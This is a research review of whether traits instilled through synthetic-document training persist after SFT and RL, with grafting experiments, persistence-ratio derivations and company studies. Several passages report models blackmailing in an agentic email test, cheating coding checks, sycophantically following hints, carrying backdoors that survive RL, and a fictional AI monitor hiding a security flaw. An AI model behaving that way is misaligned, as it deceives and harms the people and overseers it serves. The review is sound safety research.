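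A frontier model has shown the same gap between stating a value and acting on it that Baines and colleagues found with their shipping charter. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports an attempt to give Gemini 3 Flash desirable traits. The researchers first trained it on documents, such as forum threads and research papers, about a world in which Gemini has those traits, and then on example conversations that displayed them. After training on the documents, their early models could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Only later versions of the documents also improved behaviour, on most of the safety tests, while the example conversations improved it on all of them.

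Apollo Research (2026) reports a related problem in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*: its models could recall an implanted fact when asked, but the fact often didn't affect their behavior in the tests that mattered. The researchers therefore dropped the tag, sometimes left out the web pages, and wrote documents that closely resembled the test situations. For a time they also put the test prompts at the start of the documents. These steps are sensible for studying what a model does if it holds a certain belief, but they would be a mistake in a study of persistence because they tune the documents to produce the largest possible effect on one test.

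### Damage to the finished model

SDF can also change things that the documents never mention. Nutter and colleagues measured two such side effects. One is what they call reality drift, in which a model begins to treat invented things as real. They asked models in several wordings whether a given person, company, place or object was real, and compared the average probability of "real" for things that exist with the average for things that they had made up. The other is a loss of consistency in preferences. For this they had models choose between pairs drawn from 500 items, fitted a statistical model to the choices, and calculated

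D = average of |2P(x ≻ y) − 1|

where P(x ≻ y) is the fitted probability that the model prefers x to y. A model that chooses at random has a D of 0, and one with completely firm preferences has a D of 1. The measure does not depend on what the preferences are, so a model could acquire a new value without any loss of consistency.

They tried this on models with four hidden behaviours, such as promoting animal welfare or writing code that passes tests by hard-coding the answers. The table gives averages over the four, multiplied by 100. The behaviour score comes from a second model that answers six yes-or-no questions about each response.

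| Measure | Model | Original | SDF on finished model | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour score | Qwen3-14B | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| Behaviour score | Llama 3.3 70B | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |
| Gap between real and made-up things | Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Gap between real and made-up things | Llama 3.3 70B | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Consistency of preferences | Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
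| Consistency of preferences | Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |

After SDF, the Qwen model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, even though the documents had nothing to do with him. They presented many invented companies and people as real, which seems to have made the model generally more willing to believe that people and things are real. Smaller models may be more prone to such spillover. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, SDF shifted unrelated beliefs in a three-billion-parameter model, and shifted them less in an eight-billion-parameter model.

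*Your model organisms might be fried* (Tan, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports similar damage. Most of the deliberately altered models it tested had much less consistent preferences than the originals. Some of them named a fictional AI lab or model from their training documents in 15.2% of their responses, often with no connection to the prompt. One reader of the post objected that most of the evidence was weak and that these models remained about as good at being assistants as before. That may be fair for many purposes, but in an experiment on dispositions, a model with less consistent preferences may give different answers for reasons unrelated to the documents' content.

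The Gemini researchers spent weeks unable to get good results from the documents and often saw severe losses of capability. They suspect that starting from a pretrained model rather than a post-trained one helped, because the documents could not then remove chat skills learned in SFT. When they started from a post-trained model, they had to work out whether it had refused to take a harmful action or had lost the ability to use its tools, since both look like good behaviour in a safety test. Google DeepMind's post describes no RL after the documents, and the conversations that followed them taught the same traits, so the study provides little evidence for or against persistence.

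### The idea behind grafting

Nutter and colleagues suspected that the damage comes from training on documents after the model has learned to be an assistant. Grafting instead trains the adapter on the base model, where next-token prediction on documents is the normal objective. Let θ stand for a model's weights and Δ for a change in them. Post-training turns the base model into the finished one:

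θ_post = θ_base + Δ_post

The graft adds to the finished model the change that the documents made to the base model:

θ_graft = θ_post + Δ_docs = θ_base + Δ_docs + Δ_post

The right-hand side looks like real midtraining, in which the documents change the base model and post-training changes the result. The equation is true by simple arithmetic. What needs an assumption is the claim that a real midtrained model would end up with the same weights. Post-training would begin from a different place, and might therefore make a different change, Δ*_post:

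θ_midtrained = θ_base + Δ_docs + Δ*_post

Subtracting one from the other gives the error in the graft:

θ_midtrained − θ_graft = Δ*_post − Δ_post

The error is zero only if post-training changes the model in exactly the same way whether or not the model has trained on the documents. If post-training weakens what the documents taught, Δ*_post includes that effect but Δ_post does not.

Suppose a model has a single weight, and a higher weight means better behaviour. The weight starts at 0, and the documents raise it by 3. If post-training adds 1 to any starting weight, the control ends at 1 and the midtrained model at 4, so the whole effect of the documents survives. If post-training instead moves any starting weight to 1, both models end at 1 and none of the effect survives. The graft sums the change of +1 from the control's post-training and the change of +3 from the documents, so it ends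 at 4 in both cases and can't distinguish complete persistence from none.

In real networks, the effects of weight changes on behaviour need not add up, even when the weight changes themselves do. Post-training might leave everything the documents taught in place but change other parts of the network so that it no longer shows in behaviour. A graft could detect that kind of masking, but not erosion of the weight change itself. RL gives a particular reason to expect Δ*_post and Δ_post to differ, since each model trains on its own responses.

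Grafting limits damage fairly well. In the experiments with hidden behaviours, it avoided 68% to 78% of the reality drift and 35% to 73% of the loss in preference consistency. The comparison is not quite even, because the graft also produced less of the behaviour, and producing less of it would do less harm under any method. The gap was largest in the Llama model, where grafting raised the score by 15 points and ordinary SDF raised it by 47.

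A separate experiment with false facts removes most of this doubt. Nutter and colleagues stopped the ordinary SDF early, when the model believed the facts about as strongly as the grafted model did. Preference consistency was then 33, compared with 60 for the graft and 65 for the original model. They also tried adapters trained at several stages of Olmo 3 32B, and only the adapter trained before SFT left preferences intact in the final models. On the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, grafting again did less damage than SDF, though both did fairly little damage and the comparison used only one training run.

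### Comparison with a real midtrained model

A graft that does less damage may still be an inaccurate substitute. To test this, Nutter and colleagues midtrained the base version of Qwen3-14B on about 40,000 documents portraying an AI that promotes animal welfare, mixed with an equal amount of educational web text. The control model was trained on web text of the same length in place of the documents. Both models then went through SFT on 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering, with no RL.

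For ordinary SDF, they trained the control on the animal-welfare documents after its SFT. For the graft, they subtracted the control's pre-SFT weights from the midtrained model's pre-SFT weights and added the difference to the control after SFT. The subtraction removes the effect of the web text, which both models shared. The table shows averages over two training seeds.

| Measure | Control | Midtrained | SDF after SFT | Graft |
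|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour score | 29 | 46 | 66 | 72 |
| School mathematics (% correct) | 82 | 92 | 3 | 65 |
| Refusals of harmless requests (%) | 5 | 7 | 47 | 32 |
| Consistency of preferences | 18 | 16 | 11 | 14 |

Real midtraining raised the behaviour score by 17 points over the control, while ordinary SDF raised it by 37 and the graft by 44. A researcher who used only the graft would have overestimated the effect of midtraining by a factor of about two and a half. The two substitutes probably had larger effects because only the midtrained model went through SFT after training on the documents, but the experiment did not measure the behaviour before SFT, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

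The graft refused almost a third of harmless requests and the SDF model almost half, although neither substitute was meant to make the model more cautious and real midtraining barely did. Safety researchers who use these methods could mistake this side effect for a successful intervention in a test where a model can behave well by declining to act.

Nutter and colleagues conclude that grafting tracks the midtrained model better than ordinary SDF does. This is true of coherence and capability at the settings they used, but the ranking may depend on those settings. When they repeated ordinary SDF with one fifth of the learning rate, the model scored 87% in mathematics and 57 for behaviour. Both scores are closer to the midtrained model's 92% and 46 than the graft's are. They treat the lower behaviour score as a drawback of the lower learning rate, but it is an improvement if the goal is to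 imitate midtraining. This was a single run, and they did not try gentler settings for the graft, so it does not settle which method is better. It does suggest that researchers should choose the strength of a substitute by comparing it with at least one real midtraining run, instead of looking for the strongest effect.

### The blackmail test

The 14-billion-parameter experiment had no RL. To include RL, Nutter and colleagues used models that Cho and colleagues had already trained and released. These are versions of Nemotron Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. One was midtrained on equal parts of ordinary text and documents based on a constitution, a written statement of the values an AI should have. The control was midtrained on ordinary text alone. Both then went through SFT and RL. A graft can therefore be compared with a model that was trained on the documents before RL,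 which is the comparison that matters most for persistence.

In the main test, the model acts as an agent with email access at a fictional company and has an opportunity to blackmail someone. The training documents did not include this scenario. Nutter and colleagues ran the test 400 times on each model.

| Blackmail rate | Control | Midtrained | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
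| After RL | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

After RL, the real intervention had lowered the blackmail rate by 12.5 percentage points, while the graft lowered it by almost 45. Someone who ran only the graft would have reported that constitutional documents nearly eliminate blackmail in a fully post-trained model, but the model that actually went through that training still blackmailed in about a third of its runs.

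The way the researchers built the graft explains how this could happen. They took the difference in weights between the two models before SFT and added it to the control after SFT. For the result "after RL", they also added the weight change that RL had made to the control. The grafted model never produced a response in SFT or RL and never received a reward, so neither stage could act on what the documents had taught it. The label "after RL" means only that its weights include the change from RL. In the one-weight example, this is the model that ends at 4 whatever post-training does.

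Most of the evidence suggests that the graft did not avoid blackmail merely because it was too damaged to carry out a plot. After SFT, it completed about 64% of email tasks correctly in both formats tested, close to the control's 65% and 68%, and it refused only 6% of harmless requests. Its preferences were somewhat less consistent than the control's, at 54 against 62. It seems to have been a working model with a strong disposition against blackmail, which is roughly what the documents would produce if nothing came after them.

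The midtrained model gives a more modest and more useful result. With 400 runs per model, the 12.5-point gap after RL has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is probably not due to sampling chance. The 5.5-point gap after SFT could be. The gap looks larger after RL mainly because the control got worse, but the difference between the two gaps is well within the range of chance. These figures support the claim that some effect was present after RL, but they don't show whether RL strengthened it. Because there was only one trained model per arm, they also don't show how much the result would vary with another seed.

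Nutter and colleagues interpret the results as post-training undoing much of the benefit of midtraining. This is plausible, but the comparison with the graft does not prove it. The grafted model might differ from the midtrained model because SFT and RL eroded the disposition, or because the documents' weight change has an unusually strong effect when added to weights that had never adjusted to it. The researchers did not run SFT and RL on the grafted model, which would help separate these explanations.

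### Direction and survival

Grafting is more useful for predicting whether a set of documents will help or harm. Its predictions were correct for blackmail at both stages. The table shows how far such predictions can be trusted, using post-RL results from other tests of the same 120-billion-parameter models. The AI safety questions come from Tice and colleagues, and the honesty test measures how often a model lies when pressured to.

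| Test after RL | Control | Midtrained | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned answers to AI safety questions | 94.1% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| Aligned behaviour when apparently unmonitored | 95.3% | 95.9% | 98.3% |
| Consistently aligned under pressure | 88.8% | 86.9% | 95.0% |
| Lies told under pressure | 20.0% | 16.0% | 20.0% |

The graft was almost exactly right on the AI safety questions. The effect of midtraining also survived much better on these questions than the blackmail test might suggest, with a gap of 3.4 points after SFT and 4.0 after RL. The graft exaggerated the small gain in unmonitored behaviour. It showed a clear improvement in alignment under pressure, although the midtrained model was slightly worse than the control. It showed no change in lying, although the midtrained model was slightly better. Both of the midtrained model's differences are small enough to be noise, and the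 honesty test had only 75 questions. The graft therefore did not clearly get the direction of any effect wrong, but it was reliable only where the real effect was reasonably large.

A graft that shows no effect is harder to interpret. Nutter and colleagues tested emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Direct training on the medical examples produced misaligned answers 15% of the time, while the graft produced them 0.13% of the time. When the researchers multiplied the grafted weight change by three, the rate rose to 15.8%, so the disposition had transferred but was too weak to show at normal strength. They saw this only with example conversations, not with documents. Still, a team that screened interventions by grafting alone could discard one that works.

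The experiments with hidden behaviours also give some evidence of how later training affects a graft. After training on the documents, the researchers used a form of preference training to teach the models to conceal the behaviour. Before this stage, ordinary SDF scored 32 points higher than the graft on the behaviour score in Llama 3.3 70B. Afterwards the difference was 2 points. Some of the training conversations displayed the behaviour, so this stage may have taught it again to the grafted model, which had less of it. Even so, the size of an effect just after installation was a poor guide to its size one training stage later.

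A better test of persistence could combine grafting with real RL. Researchers would graft the weight change from training on the documents onto a model that has finished SFT, then give the grafted model and an unaltered copy the same RL. RL would then act on a model that already has the disposition. Both models would share the same pretraining and SFT, so the main compute requirement would be two RL runs. The test would still miss how SFT affects what the model learned from the documents. The grafted model would also probably start with too strong a disposition, but researchers could scale down the weight change to match the disposition of a real midtrained model.

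## How reinforcement learning can erase, preserve or amplify a disposition

When two models with different dispositions go through the same RL, both will probably change, so an experimenter needs to define what it means for the difference between them to survive. One definition can be derived from an idealised kind of RL, in which training adds the same amount to the log-odds of a behaviour in both models, so the gap in log-odds stays the same. Real RL departs from this ideal in several ways, some of which shrink the gap while others make it much larger.

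### The ideal case

Many RL methods subtract a penalty when a model drifts away from what it would have written before RL. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of response y before RL and π(y) its probability now. Then

KL(π, π₀) = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the average runs over the responses the model now writes. If r(y) is the reward for a response and β is the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise

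J = average of r(y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they combine into one:

J = −β × average of log[π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all possible responses. Dividing by Z gives a proper probability distribution,

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

and J becomes β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). Training can't change the first term. A KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*. The ideal result of RL is therefore the starting model, with the probability of each response multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

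Now sort the responses into those that show a trait, such as deceiving the user, and those that don't. Let A be the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's responses with the trait, and B the same average over its other responses. Adding up the probabilities in each group and dividing one total by the other cancels Z:

odds after RL = odds before RL × A/B

In logarithms, L_after = L_before + F, where L is the log-odds of the trait and F = log(A/B). The reward affects L_after only through F. If F is the same in both arms, RL shifts their log-odds equally and the gap between them does not change, even if RL makes the trait very rare.

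For example, two arms might start with misaligned choices at 45% and 9%, roughly the rates Tice and colleagues found in base models trained without and with alignment documents. Their log-odds are −0.20 and −2.31. If every misaligned response scores one point less than every other response and β is 0.5, then F is −2 and the log-odds become −2.20 and −4.31, or rates of 10% and 1.3%. The gap falls from 36 percentage points to less than 9, but the gap in log-odds is still 2.11.

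### Two persistence ratios

A persistence ratio is the gap between the arms after RL divided by the gap before it. With p for the rate of the behaviour and L for its log-odds, there are two versions:

R_points = (p_control − p_treated after RL) / (p_control − p_treated before RL)

R_log = (L_control − L_treated after RL) / (L_control − L_treated before RL)

A value of 1 means full persistence, 0 means erasure, and anything above 1 means amplification. The table shows both ratios for the same pair of arms under different values of F.

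| Shift in log-odds | Control | Treated | Gap in points | R_points | R_log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.5% | 0.2% | 1.3 | 4% | 100% |
| −2 | 10.0% | 1.3% | 8.6 | 24% | 100% |
| 0 | 45.0% | 9.0% | 36.0 | 100% | 100% |
| +2 | 85.8% | 42.2% | 43.6 | 121% | 100% |

Measured in percentage points, RL nearly erased the intervention's effect in the top row and amplified it in the bottom row, but measured in log-odds, it did neither. Percentage points are better for a developer who wants to know how much harm the documents prevent, because 1.5% and 0.2% are both low rates. Log-odds are better for a researcher who wants to know whether RL undid what the documents taught, because RL that lowers the rate in every arm will shrink the percentage-point gap without acting on the documents' effect. It seems sensible to publish the four underlying rates so that readers can calculate both.

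Neither ratio is reliable when the starting gap is small. The Nemotron blackmail test gives ratios above 200% on both scales, but these mean little because the gap after SFT could have been chance. Log-odds also magnify small differences when rates are near zero. One harmful response in 400 and four in 400 differ by 1.4 in log-odds, but a difference of three responses could easily be chance.

A better test would use more than two arms. Researchers could vary the number of documents so that the models enter RL with, for example, five different rates, then plot the log-odds after RL against the log-odds before it. The ideal formula predicts a straight line with a slope of 1, whose intercept is the shift that all the arms share. A slope near 0 would mean that RL erases the starting differences, and a slope above 1 that it amplifies them.

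### The choice of problems

With verifiable rewards, a response usually scores 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. As the penalty weakens, A/B, the factor by which RL multiplies the odds of the trait, approaches the success rate of responses with the trait divided by the success rate of those without it. Suppose the trait is cheating on coding problems, a cheat always passes, and an honest attempt passes half the time on every problem. Ideal RL eliminates the failed attempts and keeps the successful ones in their original proportions, so it only doubles the odds of cheating. The rate of cheating rises from 45% to 62% in one arm and from 9% to 17% in the other.

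The result changes if honest attempts always pass on half of the problems and never pass on the rest, even though their overall success rate is still 50%. On the solvable problems, cheating has no advantage, so its rate doesn't change. On the others, only cheating attempts score, so cheating rises to almost 100% in both arms. The average cheating rates are then about 73% and 55%. Half of the original gap between the arms remains in percentage points, and 37% of it remains in log-odds, although RL treated the two arms identically on every problem. An average over problems with different values of F need not follow the formula, even if each problem does. Separate results for problems that the model can and can't solve honestly would show that the gap nearly closed on the unsolvable problems and didn't change on the others.

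F, the factor by which RL multiplies the odds of cheating, can also differ between the arms. Documents about careful engineers might improve the treated model's honest work, so that this work passes 80% of the time instead of 50%. RL would then multiply the odds of cheating by 1.25 in the treated arm and by 2 in the control, and the log-odds gap would grow by 0.47. RL would appear to have strengthened the disposition, but the gap would have grown because the arms differed in skill.

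### Training with little or no penalty

Without a penalty, all models that always succeed earn the same reward, and the path of training determines which of them it reaches. A very weak penalty makes little difference in practice, because training usually stops long before the model reaches the optimal solution.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* works through the simplest case. The model has a score θ for each possible action and turns the scores into probabilities. At each step, RL changes the score of action i in proportion to

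πᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward)

The size of the update to an action depends on how often the model tries it and on its advantage over the average. If two actions earn the same high reward, their advantages are equal, but the more common one gets a larger increase. It becomes more common still, until the model almost always chooses it. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic and proves that, in this mathematical model, the ratio of the more common action's probability to the other's always grows.

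The effect can be large. Suppose a model initially succeeds 20% of the time, and 60% of its successful responses show a trait that has no effect on the reward. Solving Geodesic's equations for this case gives a trait share of 77% when the success rate reaches 90%, and 89% when it reaches 99%. In an arm where the share starts at 40%, it falls to 23% and then 11%. The gap between the arms grows from 20 percentage points to 79. If the shares instead start at 45% and 9%, both fall, to about 22% and 0.5%. The gap then almost doubles in log-odds but shrinks from 36 to 21 percentage points, so one persistence ratio indicates amplification and the other indicates erosion.

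When one action does earn more reward, a favorable initial disposition may only delay the model's shift to that action. Geodesic also simulated a model that can complete a task faithfully for an average reward of 0.8 or use a hack that always earns 1. If the hack started out rare enough, the model learned the faithful solution first, then switched to the hack with further training. A persistence ratio from such a run depends on when training stops, so a short RL stage could make an intervention's effect look permanent when the intervention had only delayed the hack. Measuring the disposition at several points during RL would show whether the experimental arms were converging.

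Chance also affects the outcome, because actual RL updates use a limited sample of responses, and the first few samples can determine which of two equally good actions becomes more likely. Geodesic started simulated runs from exactly equal probabilities, and they finished far apart, especially with small batches and large updates. In the version with the hack, some starting points that led to faithful behaviour in the exact calculation occasionally led to hacking when the model learned from samples.

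A similar calculation applies to motives. Geodesic modelled an AI with two ways of thinking, one that leads to good behaviour everywhere and one that leads to it only on the training tasks. Both earned the same reward, so the training curves looked identical whichever was more common at the start. But training amplified the one that started out more common, so the models behaved very differently in new situations. A difference like this between experimental arms could grow throughout RL without appearing in any measurement of reward.

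These are toy models, and Geodesic says they don't prove that the same thing happens in language models. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that it does. The researchers pretrained small models from scratch on mathematical text mixed with sets of worked problems. Each set had its own recognisable format, so they could count how often a model imitated each one. Solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use two different styles of code, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 use ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models with RL on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers.

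In every mixture tested, RL made the model converge on one format and suppress the others, usually within a single pass through the problems. One 150-million-parameter model started with 62% of its responses in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. TinyGSM responses were correct more often and soon became dominant. The ideal formula can't easily explain such a complete reversal. Under that formula, a shift from 28:62 to, say, 99:1 would require TinyGSM responses to be correct more than 200 times as often as the others. Feedback like that in Geodesic's model is a more plausible explanation.

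A second result makes persistence look harder to predict from the base model. Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data. Before RL, the new model used the two formats in about the same proportions as the old one, and the TinyGSM format was still more accurate. RL nevertheless shifted the new model to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and its final performance was worse. The two models' format use was similar before RL and almost opposite afterwards, so their persistence ratio would have divided a large gap by one close to zero. Early RL samples might have favoured OpenMathInstruct1 by chance, or the extra data might have made that format easier to improve. Repeated RL runs from each base model would help to separate these explanations.

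The strength of the KL penalty and the size of the model also affected the outcome. With a KL coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the TinyGSM format still became dominant, but the model continued to give some responses in ordinary language, and accuracy was about the same. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the same three datasets moved towards ordinary language, even though that was its least common format at the start.

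The experiment is good evidence that RL can magnify differences in pretraining data, but weaker evidence about which dispositions it would magnify. Format is not a disposition in the sense that matters for safety, and it is unusually directly connected to getting the right answer. A tendency to deceive developers may have no such connection on mathematics problems.

### Behaviours that RL rarely samples

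In the ideal formula, a large enough reward can make even a very rare behaviour common. If β is 0.1 and the behaviour earns one extra point of reward, its odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A behaviour that starts at one response in 10,000 would end up at 69%. But a real run may never produce the behaviour, since at that starting rate 5,000 responses have a 61% chance of containing no examples.

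*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested what happens to rare behaviours in games where the best choice is known. One familiar action, using a key, usually works, but the evidence sometimes favours switching to a hammer. Where the models switched often enough, RL moved their choices towards the better action, whichever it was, across six combinations of training objective and number of samples per problem. It didn't strengthen the habit of using the key, even though most of the rewarded games involved it. On new problems, RL closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible player.

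When switching was rare, the opposite happened. RL kept rewarding the key and cut the small probability that the base model had given to the hammer by between a quarter and a half. So RL can overcome a strong starting habit, but it can also suppress a behaviour that almost never appears, even where that behaviour would have earned more reward.

If pretraining documents make a harmful strategy rare enough, the model may never try it during RL and so never be rewarded for it. But documents about a good strategy may have no lasting effect if the model seldom tries that strategy during RL.

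However, the protection depends on the size of the RL run. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that generated more than 100 million responses in four weeks. If each response had a one-in-10,000 chance of showing a behaviour, the run would produce it about 10,000 times. In a small experiment, the harmful strategy could stay absent after RL in the treated arm, but the same documents might fail to prevent it in a run thousands of times as long.

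### Traits that the reward does not target

Developers rarely reward or punish a disposition directly during RL on mathematics and code. It can still spread if it tends to accompany successful responses. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to follow a trait from one generation to the next. Let s be a score for how strongly a response shows the trait, T the average score, and ω the probability of a response after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

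change in T = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s)

The first term, selection, is positive when the step makes responses with the trait more likely. The second, transmission, covers changes in the score of a given response. It is zero for a trait that researchers judge from the text alone, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero when they measure a trait inside the network, since training may change how the network represents the trait.

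For a trait that is either present or absent, with rate p, the selection term works out as

Cov(ω, s) = p(1 − p) × (average ω with the trait − average ω without it)

The odds of the trait are multiplied by the ratio of those two averages. This is the earlier result with e^(r/β) replaced by the actual effect of a training step, and it needs no assumption about penalties or ideal training. The p(1 − p) factor also shows why percentage points can mislead. The factor is 0.25 at a rate of 45% and 0.08 at 9%, so the same pressure moves the arm at 45% about three times as many percentage points as the arm at 9%. At a rate of zero the factor is zero, so selection can't change the trait.

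Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. They measured sycophancy as how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the prompt suggested it than when the prompt suggested a different wrong option. After 100 updates, models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

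This is a clear example of ordinary RL amplifying an undesirable tendency because it earned reward during training. With four options, a model that is poor at arithmetic earns more reward by following a hint that is right half the time than by guessing. The reward had no term for sycophancy, so an experimenter who read only the reward function would not have expected sycophancy to grow. The experiment had no arm with altered early data, but the effect of documents designed to make a model less sycophantic would have to withstand this pressure. Whether that effect appeared to persist could depend on an incidental detail such as the quality of the hints.

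The estimates from the Price equation closely matched the measured changes in all three seeds. Calculating ω requires the models from before and after the update, so this match is less impressive than a successful forecast would be. The equation is an identity, and the experiment confirmed that researchers can estimate its terms from samples. That makes it useful for explaining why a persistence ratio is high or low. If the arms diverged, researchers could calculate the selection term in each arm at every checkpoint to see when selection on the trait began to differ.

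*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait increase, and tests it across RL pipelines. The researchers hope that measuring these pressures will provide common ground in a debate that has so far been mostly qualitative. They also want to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause.

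*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse RL makes a model more likely to seek reward for its own sake. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a model solves a task with a trick specific to that task in 10% of its responses, and by working out what the scorer wants in 1%. With a single task, the trick gets ten times as much reinforcement as the general strategy. If the same number of responses is spread over 100 tasks, each with its own trick, each trick gets a hundredth as much reinforcement as before. The general strategy is reinforced on all of them, so it now gets ten times as much as any one trick. The hypothesis comes from a toy model that showed a similar pattern, in which enough training variety made reward-seeking dominate, however low its starting probability. On a log-log plot of training variety against starting probability, the boundary where reward-seeking began to dominate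 was close to a straight line.

If this holds in real models, early data that makes reward-seeking ten times rarer might only raise the variety of RL environments needed to bring it back. An experiment with RL on one kind of task would then make the intervention look more durable than it would be in a commercial pipeline with thousands of environments. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that its conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that reinforcing a general strategy in one environment transfers to others. RL also does not always increase reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) could not reproduce on Olmo 3 an effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported.

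### Dispositions that RL leaves alone

The derivation covers only prompts that appear in RL. Other prompts receive no reward, so the ideal solution leaves the model's behaviour on them unchanged. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on code can alter its answers to ethical questions. If a disposition rarely shows up in the RL data, RL has few chances to select for or against it directly, and a large change would have to come from this kind of spillover.

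Backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular cue, are an extreme case. *Kerkoporta* (2026) planted a backdoor in two coding models and then gave them a short round of ordinary RL. Planting it had made the models worse at normal tasks, and RL reversed most or all of that decline but hardly changed the backdoor. In the four-billion-parameter model, the backdoor succeeded 95.5% of the time after six RL steps and 96.2% after twelve. The behaviour probably had no chance to appear during RL on normal tasks, so it was neither rewarded nor punished. If it had appeared and raised the score, the Price equation implies that RL would have strengthened it, as it did with sycophancy. About a dozen steps is a very short test, though, and long training could gradually erase the behaviour through other changes to the weights.

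Broader dispositions also change surprisingly little in at least one family of commercial models. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which went through the full pipeline, including RL, with versions that received only pretraining and SFT on Google's usual mixture of examples. The two versions scored very similarly on tests of alignment dilemmas, awareness of being evaluated, and refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and on a task where the model had to speed up a program and could cheat the timing script. Scores were also very similar when other models looked for unwanted behaviours in responses to 50,000 prompts from real users.

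Google DeepMind concludes that pretraining and SFT together produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour. Its researchers had expected otherwise, and they warn that the finding may not apply to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. The finding is encouraging for pretraining interventions, since a disposition that survives SFT may have a good chance of persisting in the deployed model. It also makes SFT the obvious stage to check when an effect disappears.

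The comparison doesn't test persistence directly, because both versions of each model had the same pretraining data. Two arms with different early data might still converge or diverge during RL, even if RL barely changes the average scores of an ordinary model. The SFT examples also include responses written by models. If those models had been through RL, the SFT-only Gemini was indirectly trained on the effects of RL, which would partly explain the similar scores.

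A disposition that comes from SFT can still be hard to remove by filtering the SFT data. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* examines three traits that the SFT-only Gemini has and other models lack: expressing negative emotions, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. It reports that removing the examples that display an unwanted trait often works poorly. When it does, the trait must reach the model partly through examples that don't visibly display it, or from pretraining. This complicates any experiment that gives every arm the same standard SFT examples. Those examples might install the same hidden traits in every arm and shrink the gap between arms before RL starts, even if none of the examples is obviously connected to the disposition under test.

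## Company experiments that ran reinforcement learning after the intervention

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each trained a base model on documents about AI, put it through SFT and RL, and compared it with a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. OpenAI found that the documents made little difference to behaviour in realistic settings, while Anthropic found that the improvement persisted through RL. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the companies used different documents and RL tasks, and mostly different tests. On the one scenario that both companies tested, their results were in the same direction.

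### OpenAI's reasoning model

OpenAI tested whether Tice and colleagues' results would hold in a larger model that then goes through RL for reasoning. Its researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model the company released in 2025, and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents in which an AI takes the aligned action (about 340 million tokens), and another on the same number of documents in which the AI takes the misaligned action. The third version skipped this stage. The researchers mixed no ordinary text into the documents.

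The documents present similar situations in many genres. In a film synopsis from the aligned set, an AI called Astra reviews another AI's code and chooses to be open about what it finds. A news feature from the misaligned set describes an AI monitor that notices a security flaw in another AI's code and keeps quiet.

All three versions then went through the same SFT and RLVR, with tasks in mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training because it might have strengthened or interfered with the documents' effect, and they would not have known which. The models were therefore helpful-only, meaning they had no training to refuse harmful requests. After RL, the three versions did about equally well on graduate-level science questions and competitive programming, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain differences in behaviour.

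Because the experiment leaves out safety training, it is a clean test of RL that neither rewards nor punishes a disposition such as blackmail directly. But developers would normally add safety training before releasing a model, and the experiment doesn't show how the documents would interact with that training.

### Results at increasing distance from the documents

The effect was clearest on the multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues had used to generate the documents. The model with aligned documents did best, followed by the model with no documents and then the model with misaligned documents. The differences were smaller on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. They were also smaller than in the original study. All three models gave far more aligned answers than the original models had, which left less room for a difference.

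Tice and colleagues also found that misaligned documents made their models worse when added late, but better when included throughout pretraining. OpenAI only added them late, so its experiment can't show whether that reversal would happen in a larger model.

During RL, the share of aligned answers stayed level or fell slightly in the model trained on aligned documents and in the model trained on neither kind of document. In the model trained on misaligned documents, it rose and then fell. The gap between the aligned-document and misaligned-document models would probably have been smaller if RL had stopped halfway, so a single measurement at the end of a short run could mislead.

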